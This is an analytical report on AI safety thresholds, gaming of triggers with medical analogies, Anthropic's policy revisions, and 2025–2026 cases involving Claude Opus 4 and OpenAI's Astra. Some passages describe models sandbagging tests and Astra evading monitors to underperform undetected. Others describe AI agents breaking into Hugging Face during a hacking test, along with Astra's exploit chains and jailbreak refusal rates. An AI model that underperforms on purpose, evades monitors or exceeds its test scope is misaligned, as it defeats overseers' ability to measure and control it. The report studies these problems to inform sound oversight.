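Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, and ten years pass without one. The first expert had given this a probability of $0.997^{10}$, or 97%, and the second had given it 86%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.13, so the ten years are hardly any evidence about who is right. For a ratio of 20, people would have to wait $n$ years, where

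$$\left(\frac{0.997}{0.985}\right)^n = 20 \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx 247$$

The risk would also have to stay the same for all that time, but AI models change every few months. An epidemic would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but the estimate is meant to help prevent one.

Higher estimates are easier to check. If 18 kinds of risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2031, an average of at least 1.8 of them should cause one. If none does, the experts were probably too pessimistic. But even if their estimates were right and the risks were independent, there would be up to a 15% chance of no catastrophe, and the chance could be higher if the risks tend to occur together.

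### The parts that researchers can check

The Active Site trial is the best example of checking one step in a risk estimate. Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helped novices with laboratory work, which people estimating biological risk previously had to guess. Parry and colleagues then told their forecasters the result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

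That is a small change for people who had expected about five times as many successes with AI. The trial covered only one step, and an attacker would also need a suitable pathogen, a plan and the will to carry it out. Before making their final estimates, the forecasters also said what they would conclude from later trials. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. Such answers show outsiders in advance how much a result would change the estimates. The forecasters also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Researchers could check these predictions by repeating the trial in those years.

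Cyberattacks provide far more data because small ones happen all the time, but it is hard to establish how much damage they do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's figure for 2024 is only $16.6 billion, but it covers only losses that people reported to the FBI, while the global estimate also includes spending on defence. A risk model could look accurate or wildly wrong depending on which figure someone used to check it.

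Finding out what AI contributed is harder still. Jackson and colleagues say in their workshop report that public records of software flaws don't usually mention AI, even when other sources confirm its role. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will have fewer recent attacks without it for comparison. Near misses could help, since they are more common than disasters, but few people document them well. Common small attacks also reveal little about the largest ones, which may do most of the damage.

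Incidents can still expose a doubtful estimate. The Berkeley researchers suggest giving a risk model only the information available before a known attack and seeing whether it predicts the attack. They mention a campaign reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work for Chinese state-sponsored hackers. A month later, SaferAI published its estimate that the best AI models of the time *reduced* the expected damage from espionage by the most capable state hackers. The campaign is a reason to recheck that part of the risk model, although one campaign can't show that total damage went up, and these hackers may not have been in the top category. Murray and colleagues already suspected a flaw, because their simulated experts had given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

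Some checks don't require outcomes. Analysts can change one input at a time and see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of attackers barely changes the result but a small change in one step reverses the conclusion, they know to study that step next. They can also look for contradictions, such as when one of SaferAI's nine human experts, apparently without noticing, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline. Analysts can find careless or fragile estimates this way, but an estimate can pass all of these checks and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

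Forecasts of test results give the quickest feedback, and developers could ask their staff to make them before testing each new model. But accuracy on these forecasts is a poor guide to whose views on catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so choosing the best short-term forecasters wouldn't have settled the disagreement about those risks.

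### Principled or reliable

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered whether developers should base their decisions on risk or on capabilities. They concluded that risk thresholds are more principled, because they limit the harm that people care about, but that capability thresholds are easier to evaluate reliably.

Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In the British nuclear industry, it is unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits like these would help companies spend safety money where it prevents the most harm. Setting a limit in advance also prevents a company from waiting to see how large a risk is before deciding how much is acceptable. And since the limit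 doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers can switch to better ones.

Their main objection is that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds and use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. Companies should then base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds, with risk estimates informing a decision but not determining it. They would give the estimates more weight if these became more reliable.

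The methods have improved since then, but there is little sign that the estimates have become reliable enough to act on. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply Koessler and colleagues' approach in July 2026. For cyberattacks, they produced a formula for expected harm, but most of the inputs were illustrative values they chose, and they say the calculation doesn't determine whether a company should release a model. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. Under the EU's code, companies should model serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues found in September 2026 that there was still no agreement on which methods qualified.

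Capability thresholds have meanwhile lost much of the advantage that Koessler and colleagues described, mainly because they have become harder to evaluate. In 2024 a developer could often point to a test that its model failed. Models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the developer has to judge how much the remaining evidence matters, and experts can disagree about that almost as much as they do about a probability.

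The newer work also shows that risk estimates are better evidence that a risk is too high than that it is acceptable. SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only some of the ways people could misuse AI for cyberattacks, and participants in the workshop pointed out that the total from such a list is likely to be too low. If that total exceeds a risk threshold, the developer has good reason to act, provided the individual estimates aren't too high. If it is below the threshold, the missing scenarios could still bring the actual risk above it.

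### What a rough number is good for

A numerical estimate lets people find the assumption they disagree with. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

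This estimate implies that an average epidemic kills about 1.4 million people (12,000 divided by the increase of 0.85 percentage points). Someone who thinks 200,000 is more realistic can redo the calculation and get 1,700 expected deaths a year. They couldn't correct a statement that an attack is "very unlikely" in this way.

People may repeat the 12,000 figure and forget how uncertain it is. More detail can make this worse. Participants in the workshop doubted that very elaborate risk models were worthwhile with so little data, because the detail gives a false sense of accuracy. They preferred to combine several rough methods and aim for the right order of magnitude. If the methods disagree about the amount of damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, the ranking may be enough to decide which to build first.

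A calculation can also hide a political choice. No formula can show whether the benefits of AI would justify 12,000 expected deaths a year. Averaging makes a 1% chance of a million deaths equal to 10,000 certain deaths, though many people would consider the first much worse. The Berkeley researchers say that what is intolerable is a question for society, not statistics, and that the people exposed to the risk have little control over the companies creating it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the strongest claim to set the limit. A capability threshold with no risk estimate attached still implies a choice about how much risk to accept.

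How accurate an estimate must be depends on the decision it informs. If the GovAI estimate is right, a safeguard that prevented half of the extra damage would be worth about $50 billion a year. If the estimate is 100 times too high, the safeguard would still be worth $500 million a year. A filter that cost $50 million a year would be a good investment in either case, unless attackers could easily get the same help from another model. Nobody yet has an estimate accurate enough to decide whether to withhold a model that brings its users $5 billion a year in benefits. Withholding it would be right if the GovAI estimate is correct and a serious mistake if the estimate is 100 times too high.

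## What happens when those who apply the trigger have a stake in the result?

In medicine, people with a stake in a trigger often shift the result in their favour. American hospitals put patients in intensive care to get them liver transplants, and German hospitals recorded newborns as a few grams lighter than they were to earn higher payments. An AI developer is in a similar position when it decides whether its own model needs expensive safeguards, since it usually runs the tests itself and can rewrite its definition of danger.

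People can game the result in three ways. They can alter an input, for instance by giving a patient a treatment that earns priority. They can move cases near a threshold to the better side, which leaves a suspicious cluster of results there. Or they can change the definition of what counts.

### Beds and pumps that earn priority

Until March 2002, American patients in intensive care ranked above all other patients on their local waiting list for a liver, regardless of how ill each patient was. Doctors decide who goes into intensive care, so a hospital could move a patient up the list by admitting them to it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, fined the University of Illinois $2 million for abusing the system. According to press reports, some of the university's intensive care patients spent weekends at home, and one was in a restaurant when a liver became available.

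The national transplant network then stopped taking intensive care into account and instead ranked patients by MELD, a score that combines three blood-test results using fixed weights. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* compared the year before the change with the year after. The share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though recipients were slightly sicker on average after the change.

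The drop was larger where hospitals competed. The share fell from 26.8% to 14.1% in areas with several transplant centres, and from 13.8% to 10.4% in areas with only one. In the areas with several centres, the average MELD score of recipients from intensive care also rose from 26 to 31, which suggests that hospitals had previously been admitting patients who didn't need intensive care.

Yet Snyder found no evidence that the wrong patients had received livers. Each competing hospital seems to have moved its own sickest patients up the list, so the effects largely cancelled out. This can happen in a ranking because only the order matters, but under a fixed threshold for AI safeguards, a second company that understates its model's abilities adds to the danger from the first.

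Heart patients have had a similar system since October 2018, when the network began giving high priority to people on certain temporary devices that help the heart pump. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) covers 384 admissions to 14 cardiac intensive care units for shock caused by worsening heart failure. At seven units in American transplant centres, the share of these patients on temporary devices rose from 25.4% to 42.6%. At the other seven, in Canada or at hospitals without a transplant programme, it stayed at about 24%.

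The national figures show a larger rise but are harder to interpret. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) cites an analysis in which the share of patients who had temporary devices before their transplant rose from 13.5% to 44.5%. Part of that rise is automatic, because the new policy directs more hearts to patients already on devices. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) accounted for this by classifying earlier patients under the new rules. It found that the share of patients in the second-highest class was 14 percentage points higher than expected.

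The heart patients did have the devices, so nobody could detect the change by checking the records for accuracy. Many of the doctors may have acted in good faith. James and Smith point out that there are no standard criteria for starting these treatments, and a device that brings a transplant closer may well be the best choice for that patient.

Hospitals can also request an exception by arguing to a regional board that a patient is as urgent as those who meet the standard criteria. The 2018 policy was partly meant to make exceptions rarer, but they grew to 30–40% of listings. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, found that the boards approved 96.9% of 21,596 applications. The paper cites earlier research in which patients with exceptions were less likely to die while waiting than patients who met the criteria,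 so the boards have probably been too generous.

The boards also review the requests too late. A patient gets the higher priority as soon as the hospital applies, and a quarter of the 8,269 patients in the study had a new heart before the board received the application. The boards later rejected requests for 115 of these patients, who had overtaken more than 7,000 others. For livers, a national board has reviewed non-standard requests in advance since 2019. Ahn and colleagues report that it approves fewer of them and that deaths on the waiting list haven't increased. A developer that releases a model before outsiders can examine the developer's reasoning is repeating the late review used for hearts.

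### Newborns just under 1,500 grams

Since 2003, German hospitals have received a fixed payment for each newborn that depends partly on birth weight, with eight cutoffs between 600 and 2,500 grams. A baby recorded at 1,490 grams brings in about €13,500 more than one recorded at 1,510 grams, though their care should cost nearly the same. *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) examined the official weights of about 10 million babies born between 1996 and 2010.

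In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480 to 1,499 grams and only 65 at 1,500 to 1,519. Jürges and Köberlein estimate that staff shifted the recorded weights of about 12,100 babies below a cutoff between 2003 and 2010, which earned the hospitals about €114 million. The yearly number grew from 562 in the first year to 2,012 in the last.

More accurate scales can't explain the shift. The researchers found no similar shift at 1,100 or 1,700 grams, where the payment doesn't change, or among stillborn babies, whose weight doesn't affect what the hospital receives. Hospitals that went on to treat the babies, and so received the extra money, recorded more weights that qualified for it than other hospitals did.

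Staff were more likely to record a falsely low weight for babies who would probably need long and expensive care. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that doctors and midwives found it easier to cheat when the false weight brought the payment closer to the real cost. If so, people bend a rule more readily when they think it gives the wrong answer.

The gaming seems to have cost insurers money without affecting the babies. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann found that a recorded weight below a cutoff did not change the quantity or quality of care. A safeguard trigger is different because its result decides whether people get the protection.

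No auditor could have proved that a particular weight was false, since newborns lose about 10% of their weight in the first few days. The gaming was visible only in the pattern across thousands of births. AI developers don't produce enough results for that kind of check. If five models scored close to a cutoff and all fell just below it, an outsider might be suspicious, but this would happen by chance about 3% of the time if each was equally likely to land on either side. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial fell just short of its cutoff, but a single near miss is not evidence of gaming, particularly as the company applied the safeguards anyway.

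### Gaming a weighted score

Birth weight cutoffs invite gaming because a few grams can be worth thousands of euros. A statistical model with a continuous output has no cutoffs, but people can still game it. The American government pays private Medicare plans more for members with higher risk scores, which it calculates from the diagnoses the plans report. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. Geruso and Layton (*Upcoding*, 2020) found that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, a difference that cost the public billions of dollars.

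Jürges and Köberlein explain that coding a patient into a better-paid group can be fraud, but it can also mean recording real conditions more thoroughly. Either way, the scores lose their calibration. A formula fitted to patients whose doctors record few diagnoses will overstate the costs of patients whose doctors record everything.

In UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), Geruso recommends that payment formulas give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. This is simple to do in a weighted model, but a plain count can only drop the sign altogether.

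But a weighted score can also be easier to game than a count. In the earlier example, four of the five tests are weak and the fifth, test E, is strong. Suppose a model is positive on three weak tests and on E, so its calculated probability of danger is 89.9%, and the developer finds an excuse to rerun test E until the result is negative. The count falls from four to three, which still activates a rule that requires three positives, but the probability falls to 10.8%, which is too low to activate a trigger set at 15%.

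The outcome is different if the developer can influence only a weak test. A model that is positive on two weak tests and E has a count of three and a probability of 59.7%. If one of the weak results becomes negative, the count falls to two and the counting rule no longer fires, but the probability is 19.8%, which is still enough to fire the 15% trigger. The safer design therefore depends on which test the developer can influence. Medicare's payments rise gradually with the score, but a safeguard trigger based on a probability still has a threshold that a developer may want to stay under.

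The medical cases suggest asking how much choice people have over the inputs, and who records them, before asking whether the trigger is a counting rule or a weighted model. The liver reform worked largely because hospitals have less control over a blood test result than over whether a patient is put in intensive care. The reform also replaced a cruder points system with a weighted score, so the data can't fully separate the two effects, but the fall in intensive care use is hard to attribute to the weighting. But using a physical measurement isn't enough by itself. Weight in grams is as objective as any blood test, and German hospitals gamed it because their own staff read the scales.

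AI developers do badly on both questions. A capability score depends heavily on elicitation, so a company can lower the score by giving its testers less time, without falsifying anything. The company also usually records the score and decides what it means. Replacing a counting rule with a calibrated model would not change any of this.

### Karnofsky's argument about incentives

Anthropic's main response to this problem has been to make it less burdensome to admit that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky explains why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, people expected that crossing the next thresholds would oblige Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought models might well cross them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without a pause or something close to one. This part of the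 argument is fairly well supported, since even one of the harshest critics to comment on his essay had been telling Anthropic's staff for years that the security goal was unachievable.

Karnofsky also assumes a pause would have badly damaged Anthropic and done the public little good. He expects competitors would have carried on, and some would have welcomed the opportunity. He also doubts the evidence would have persuaded many people outside the company. Nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so he fears a pause would have looked like crying wolf. This political forecast is the most disputable step in his argument, since Williams and Freund think a pause could have spurred others to act.

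Deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold required judgement, and those deciding worked for the company that would have to pause. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is useful evidence because it is unflattering to his employer, though it also supports a revision that he led.

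Even honest staff might set the action threshold too high, as its formula shows. Suppose that, for society, the benefit of a filter on a dangerous model is 99 times the harm of a filter on a harmless one. Society's threshold is then 1%. If the company bears all of the harm from the filter but only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, its ratio is 9.9 and its threshold is about 9%.

Suppose instead that crossing the line triggers a pause, which costs society and the company ten times as much as the filter but prevents no more harm. Society's threshold rises to about 9% and the company's to about 50%. If a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, society would want the company to declare that the model has crossed the line, and the company would prefer not to. With the filter, they would disagree only about models with a 1% to 9% chance of being dangerous. Lighter consequences therefore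 reduce the conflict of interest, as Karnofsky argues, but don't eliminate it.

He also describes a rule that worked when the consequences were bearable. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for biological and chemical weapons without the old policy, because the public goal got many departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise have neglected. He concludes that goals should be ambitious but achievable. The drawback is that a company then chooses its safeguards based on what it can manage, which may be less than the danger requires.

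The transplant network's liver reform reduced the pressure by taking away hospitals' control over the input, while leaving the prize as valuable as before. Anthropic instead made crossing the threshold less burdensome, and its own staff still make most of the judgement. Karnofsky's reason for not requiring outside review sooner is that suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them, and the company would struggle to answer an unfair review without revealing secrets. Anthropic still intends to get regular outside reviews before it has to. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help suitable organisations develop by committing to work with them.

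### The case for fixed rules

People who favour fixed rules draw the opposite conclusion from the same conflict of interest. They argue that a company likely to favour convenient answers should set the threshold and the consequence before it knows the result, leaving itself as little as possible to decide afterwards. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he objects that a company can easily commit itself to the wrong thing. He worries, for instance, that the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing model theft and to neglect duller work that would have made the whole company more secure. He also expects staff who find a rule unreasonable to follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

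The medical evidence partly supports each side. German midwives had a fixed rule with exact cutoffs, so they knew which number to write down to get the result they wanted. The heart boards had discretion, and they approved nearly everything. A fixed rule seems to help only if the people bound by it can't easily change the measurement, and discretion seems to help only if the people using it have no stake in the result.

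A fixed rule also has to stay fixed, and Anthropic's critics say the company failed to keep its rule fixed. One of them, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic therefore regards version 3 of the policy as a broken promise. The critic also says that some people relied on that promise, supporting a race against China because they believed Anthropic would be able to stop Chinese spies from getting its models.

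Karnofsky replies that he never saw the policy as a promise to stop while others carried on. He and METR had recommended escape clauses from the start, and they hoped mainly that voluntary policies would lead to regulation. He also denies that Anthropic could change its policy on a whim, because this revision took about a year of work.

An Anthropic employee whom the critic had quoted gave a different defence. The employee had said only that the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, which was true at the time. The critic compared this to a website that assures a user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then a week later uses a clause in that policy to change the rules and shares the user's messages. The user would still feel deceived, even though the assurance was accurate when it was given.

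The critic has the stronger argument. A company can reserve the right to revise its policy, but outsiders need to know how likely a commitment is to change in order to decide how far to rely on it. Staff who call it binding are telling them that it won't change. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the revision, but they say the company failed to correct people who believed the pause commitment was binding. Some of those people now trust its new commitments less.

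### Four versions of one threshold

The changes to Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research show how hard it is to tell gaming from honest revision. The table lists the main versions, as described by Williams and Freund and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), along with the July revision.

| Version | When a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Lower threshold: it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper threshold: it can dramatically speed up AI progress |
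| 3.0 (February 2026) | It can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | It can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest pace seen without such help |

The February revision, version 3.0, removed the lower threshold. Under version 2.2, a model that could do a junior researcher's job would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, the same model triggered nothing unless it also doubled the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which would fill part of the gap left by the February revision.

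The April revision compares progress with an estimate of the pace Anthropic would have achieved without AI, instead of with the 2018–2024 pace. Suppose progress was ninefold a year from 2018 to 2024, that extra chips alone would now make it 27-fold, and that AI tools raise it further to 81-fold. This is double the 2018–2024 pace, because 81 is $9^2$, so it meets the February version but not the April one. Meeting the April version would require doubling the 27-fold pace, which means $27^2$, or 729-fold. Anthropic made the change for a sensible reason, to exclude progress that comes from more staff or computing power. But outsiders can estimate the past pace for themselves, while nobody can observe the pace Anthropic would have achieved without AI.

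The change could also make the trigger easier to meet, since AI that only made up for a chip shortage could meet the April version but not the February one. Anthropic ruled this out in July by adding the comparison with the fastest earlier pace.

So the February and July revisions made the threshold harder to reach, as a sceptic would expect from a company that didn't want to reach it, and the April one could have moved it in either direction. But Anthropic published the changes, and in November it declared the threshold met anyway because of what it expected from future models. That fits Karnofsky's prediction that companies will be more candid when candour does them less harm, though the models had also become more capable. Outsiders could judge such revisions more easily if, for about a year after each one, developers reported whether their models had reached the old threshold as well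 as the new one.

### Models that work below their ability

A hospital's interest in getting a liver for a patient doesn't change the patient's blood, but an AI model's test result can depend on how the model responds to being tested. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model performs worse in a test than it would for an attacker, the score is too low even if the company and its testers are honest.

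Suppose dangerous models underperformed on all five tests in the earlier example, so that each test caught only 62.5% as many of them as before. The weak tests would then catch 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and test E would catch 37.5% instead of 60%. The sensitivity of the three-of-five rule would fall from 91% to 45%.

A rule that fires on a single positive test would hold up much better, with a sensitivity of 96%, but it would also put safeguards on 87% of harmless models. A weighted model wouldn't solve the problem either. If its weights came from models that did their best on the tests, it would estimate the probability of danger after five negative results at 0.06%, when the true probability would be 3.3%.

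More tests don't help if the same model underperforms on all of them. Suppose one dangerous model in ten hides its ability in every test and the rest behave normally. No number of tests can then raise sensitivity above 90%. Five negative results would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 8.1%, because most of the dangerous models that pass all five would be hiding their ability.

Independent testers would remove the company's stake in the result, but they would get the same low scores from a model that performs below its ability. Someone has to check for this separately, and repeat the check for each new model because its training will be different.

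## What happened when AI models reached thresholds in 2025 and 2026?

In three well-documented cases, developers acted on a threshold before they had shown that any model was past it. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model needed them. OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and it confirmed those abilities within a month. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

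### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy called for ASL-3 protections unless staff had established that a model was far enough below the threshold for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It presented the protections as a precaution that the policy allowed, but on a strict reading, the policy required them when there was doubt.

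In Anthropic's planning trial, the improvement from using Opus 4 was 2.53-fold, just under the preset cutoff of 2.8. Anthropic would have cleared the model if it had relied on the score alone, but its staff decided that the result was too close to the cutoff to do so.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 with only the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, and it concluded that Opus 4 did not need protections stronger than ASL-3. Its staff were therefore unsure only about whether Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold.

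The decision didn't delay the release of Opus 4, because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic had judged in February 2025 that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them but that models in the near future might, so it started work on them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). About three months later, it was able to apply them on the day it released Opus 4. If the safeguards had still been a year away, the same doubt would have meant holding back the company's best model, and staff might have found the evidence more reassuring.

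Anthropic aimed the new classifiers at long, step-by-step help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up. To protect the model's weights from theft, it set up more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access. Another control limits how fast data can leave the secure system. If a model's files took up two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes a second, copying them would take more than two days, which would give staff time to notice.

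Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It never reached that conclusion, and its current policy commits it to protections at least as strong for models past the threshold. A precaution can easily become permanent when nobody has set a date or a test for ending it. That seems acceptable here because the protections are a moderate burden, but a developer would find an indefinite pause much harder to accept.

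Even after the trigger fired, the safeguard didn't cover everyone. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders spent much of that time debating whether Opus 4 had needed the safeguards, and nobody noticed that some traffic lacked them. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. It also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

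### Astra and the Critical level for hacking

In early August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its evidence was a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts. It announced the decision within a day, on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond the High level.

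OpenAI's next steps fit Pauker and Kassirer's idea of two thresholds, a lower one for further testing and a higher one for full treatment. While it kept testing, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with software tools, and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

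OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Monitoring can also trigger a pause without proof of a breach. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

It is unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI was already dealing with an accident. Shortly before, AI agents taking one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements.

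Astra played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had never rated any other model Critical, so a model below the highest threshold had helped cause a real security incident. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had rated the model wrongly, since the Critical level describes much greater abilities. But the accident led to a training pause that no capability threshold had required.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated, because information about the flaws could have been in Astra's training data. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown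 flaws.

Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't automatically mean the threshold was met. One way to meet it is to find and exploit flaws of every severity in "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system. Someone had to judge that these were typical enough, and OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to the company's leadership.

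On 1 September, OpenAI announced in one post that it had rated the model Critical and had concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its suspicion. OpenAI's promise in the framework to halt development of a Critical model had little effect, because the company had prepared the safeguards while it was still unsure of the rating.

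OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. These false alarms would affect users even if the Critical rating is right.

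OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. This would weaken a later claim that a similar model had fallen short of a threshold, since that model might have scored low on purpose. It doesn't weaken the case that Astra is dangerous, because underperformance can't explain a high score.

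### What outside testers found

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The last row of the table gives the institute's result, and the number of runs comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

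| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same, hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attacks from start to finish | 27% | 59% |
| Breaking into Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Irregular's scores show a large improvement but no obvious place for a cutoff. A rule that required one success on an elite task would have cleared Astra, while a rule that required success on half of the easy tasks would not have. Astra also did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the difficulty grades are not a reliable scale for setting a cutoff.

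The two models' results differ far more on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that the designers had not deliberately planted any route into the network, and that the models found their own without human help. This is close to the other way of meeting OpenAI's threshold, which is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

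Eleven successes in eleven runs still leave some uncertainty about the success rate $r$. Reversing the earlier calculation for repeated failures gives

$$r^{11} = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 0.76$$

With 95% confidence, Astra would therefore succeed against this network at least 76% of the time. The figure doesn't measure how it would do against other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A company with an alert security team would be harder to break into, though an attacker might not need such a high success rate.

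The result supports OpenAI's rating, and it comes from a government body with no product to sell. But it came three months after the release, too late to affect the original decision. Because two models now pass the test every time, it will be of little use for showing that a stronger model is safe.

### A disputed judgement about AI research

Anthropic had much less evidence when it assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low, but METR found this conclusion inadequately supported.

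METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a weak survey of its staff, and for focusing on full automation while overlooking the acceleration that could come before it. An AI system that does 80% of a researcher's work can greatly speed up a laboratory's work, even though it can't replace the researcher. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR updated its review to reflect them.

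Tests of the next model, Claude Mythos 5, were also inconclusive. In June, METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do, but it did too well for the tasks to show an upper limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

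On 14 August, Anthropic published a second Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless estimated the acceleration at less than twofold, judged the threshold unmet, and rated the risk from automated research as low.

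In its review of this judgement, published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. Zinner describes how METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private version of the report. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

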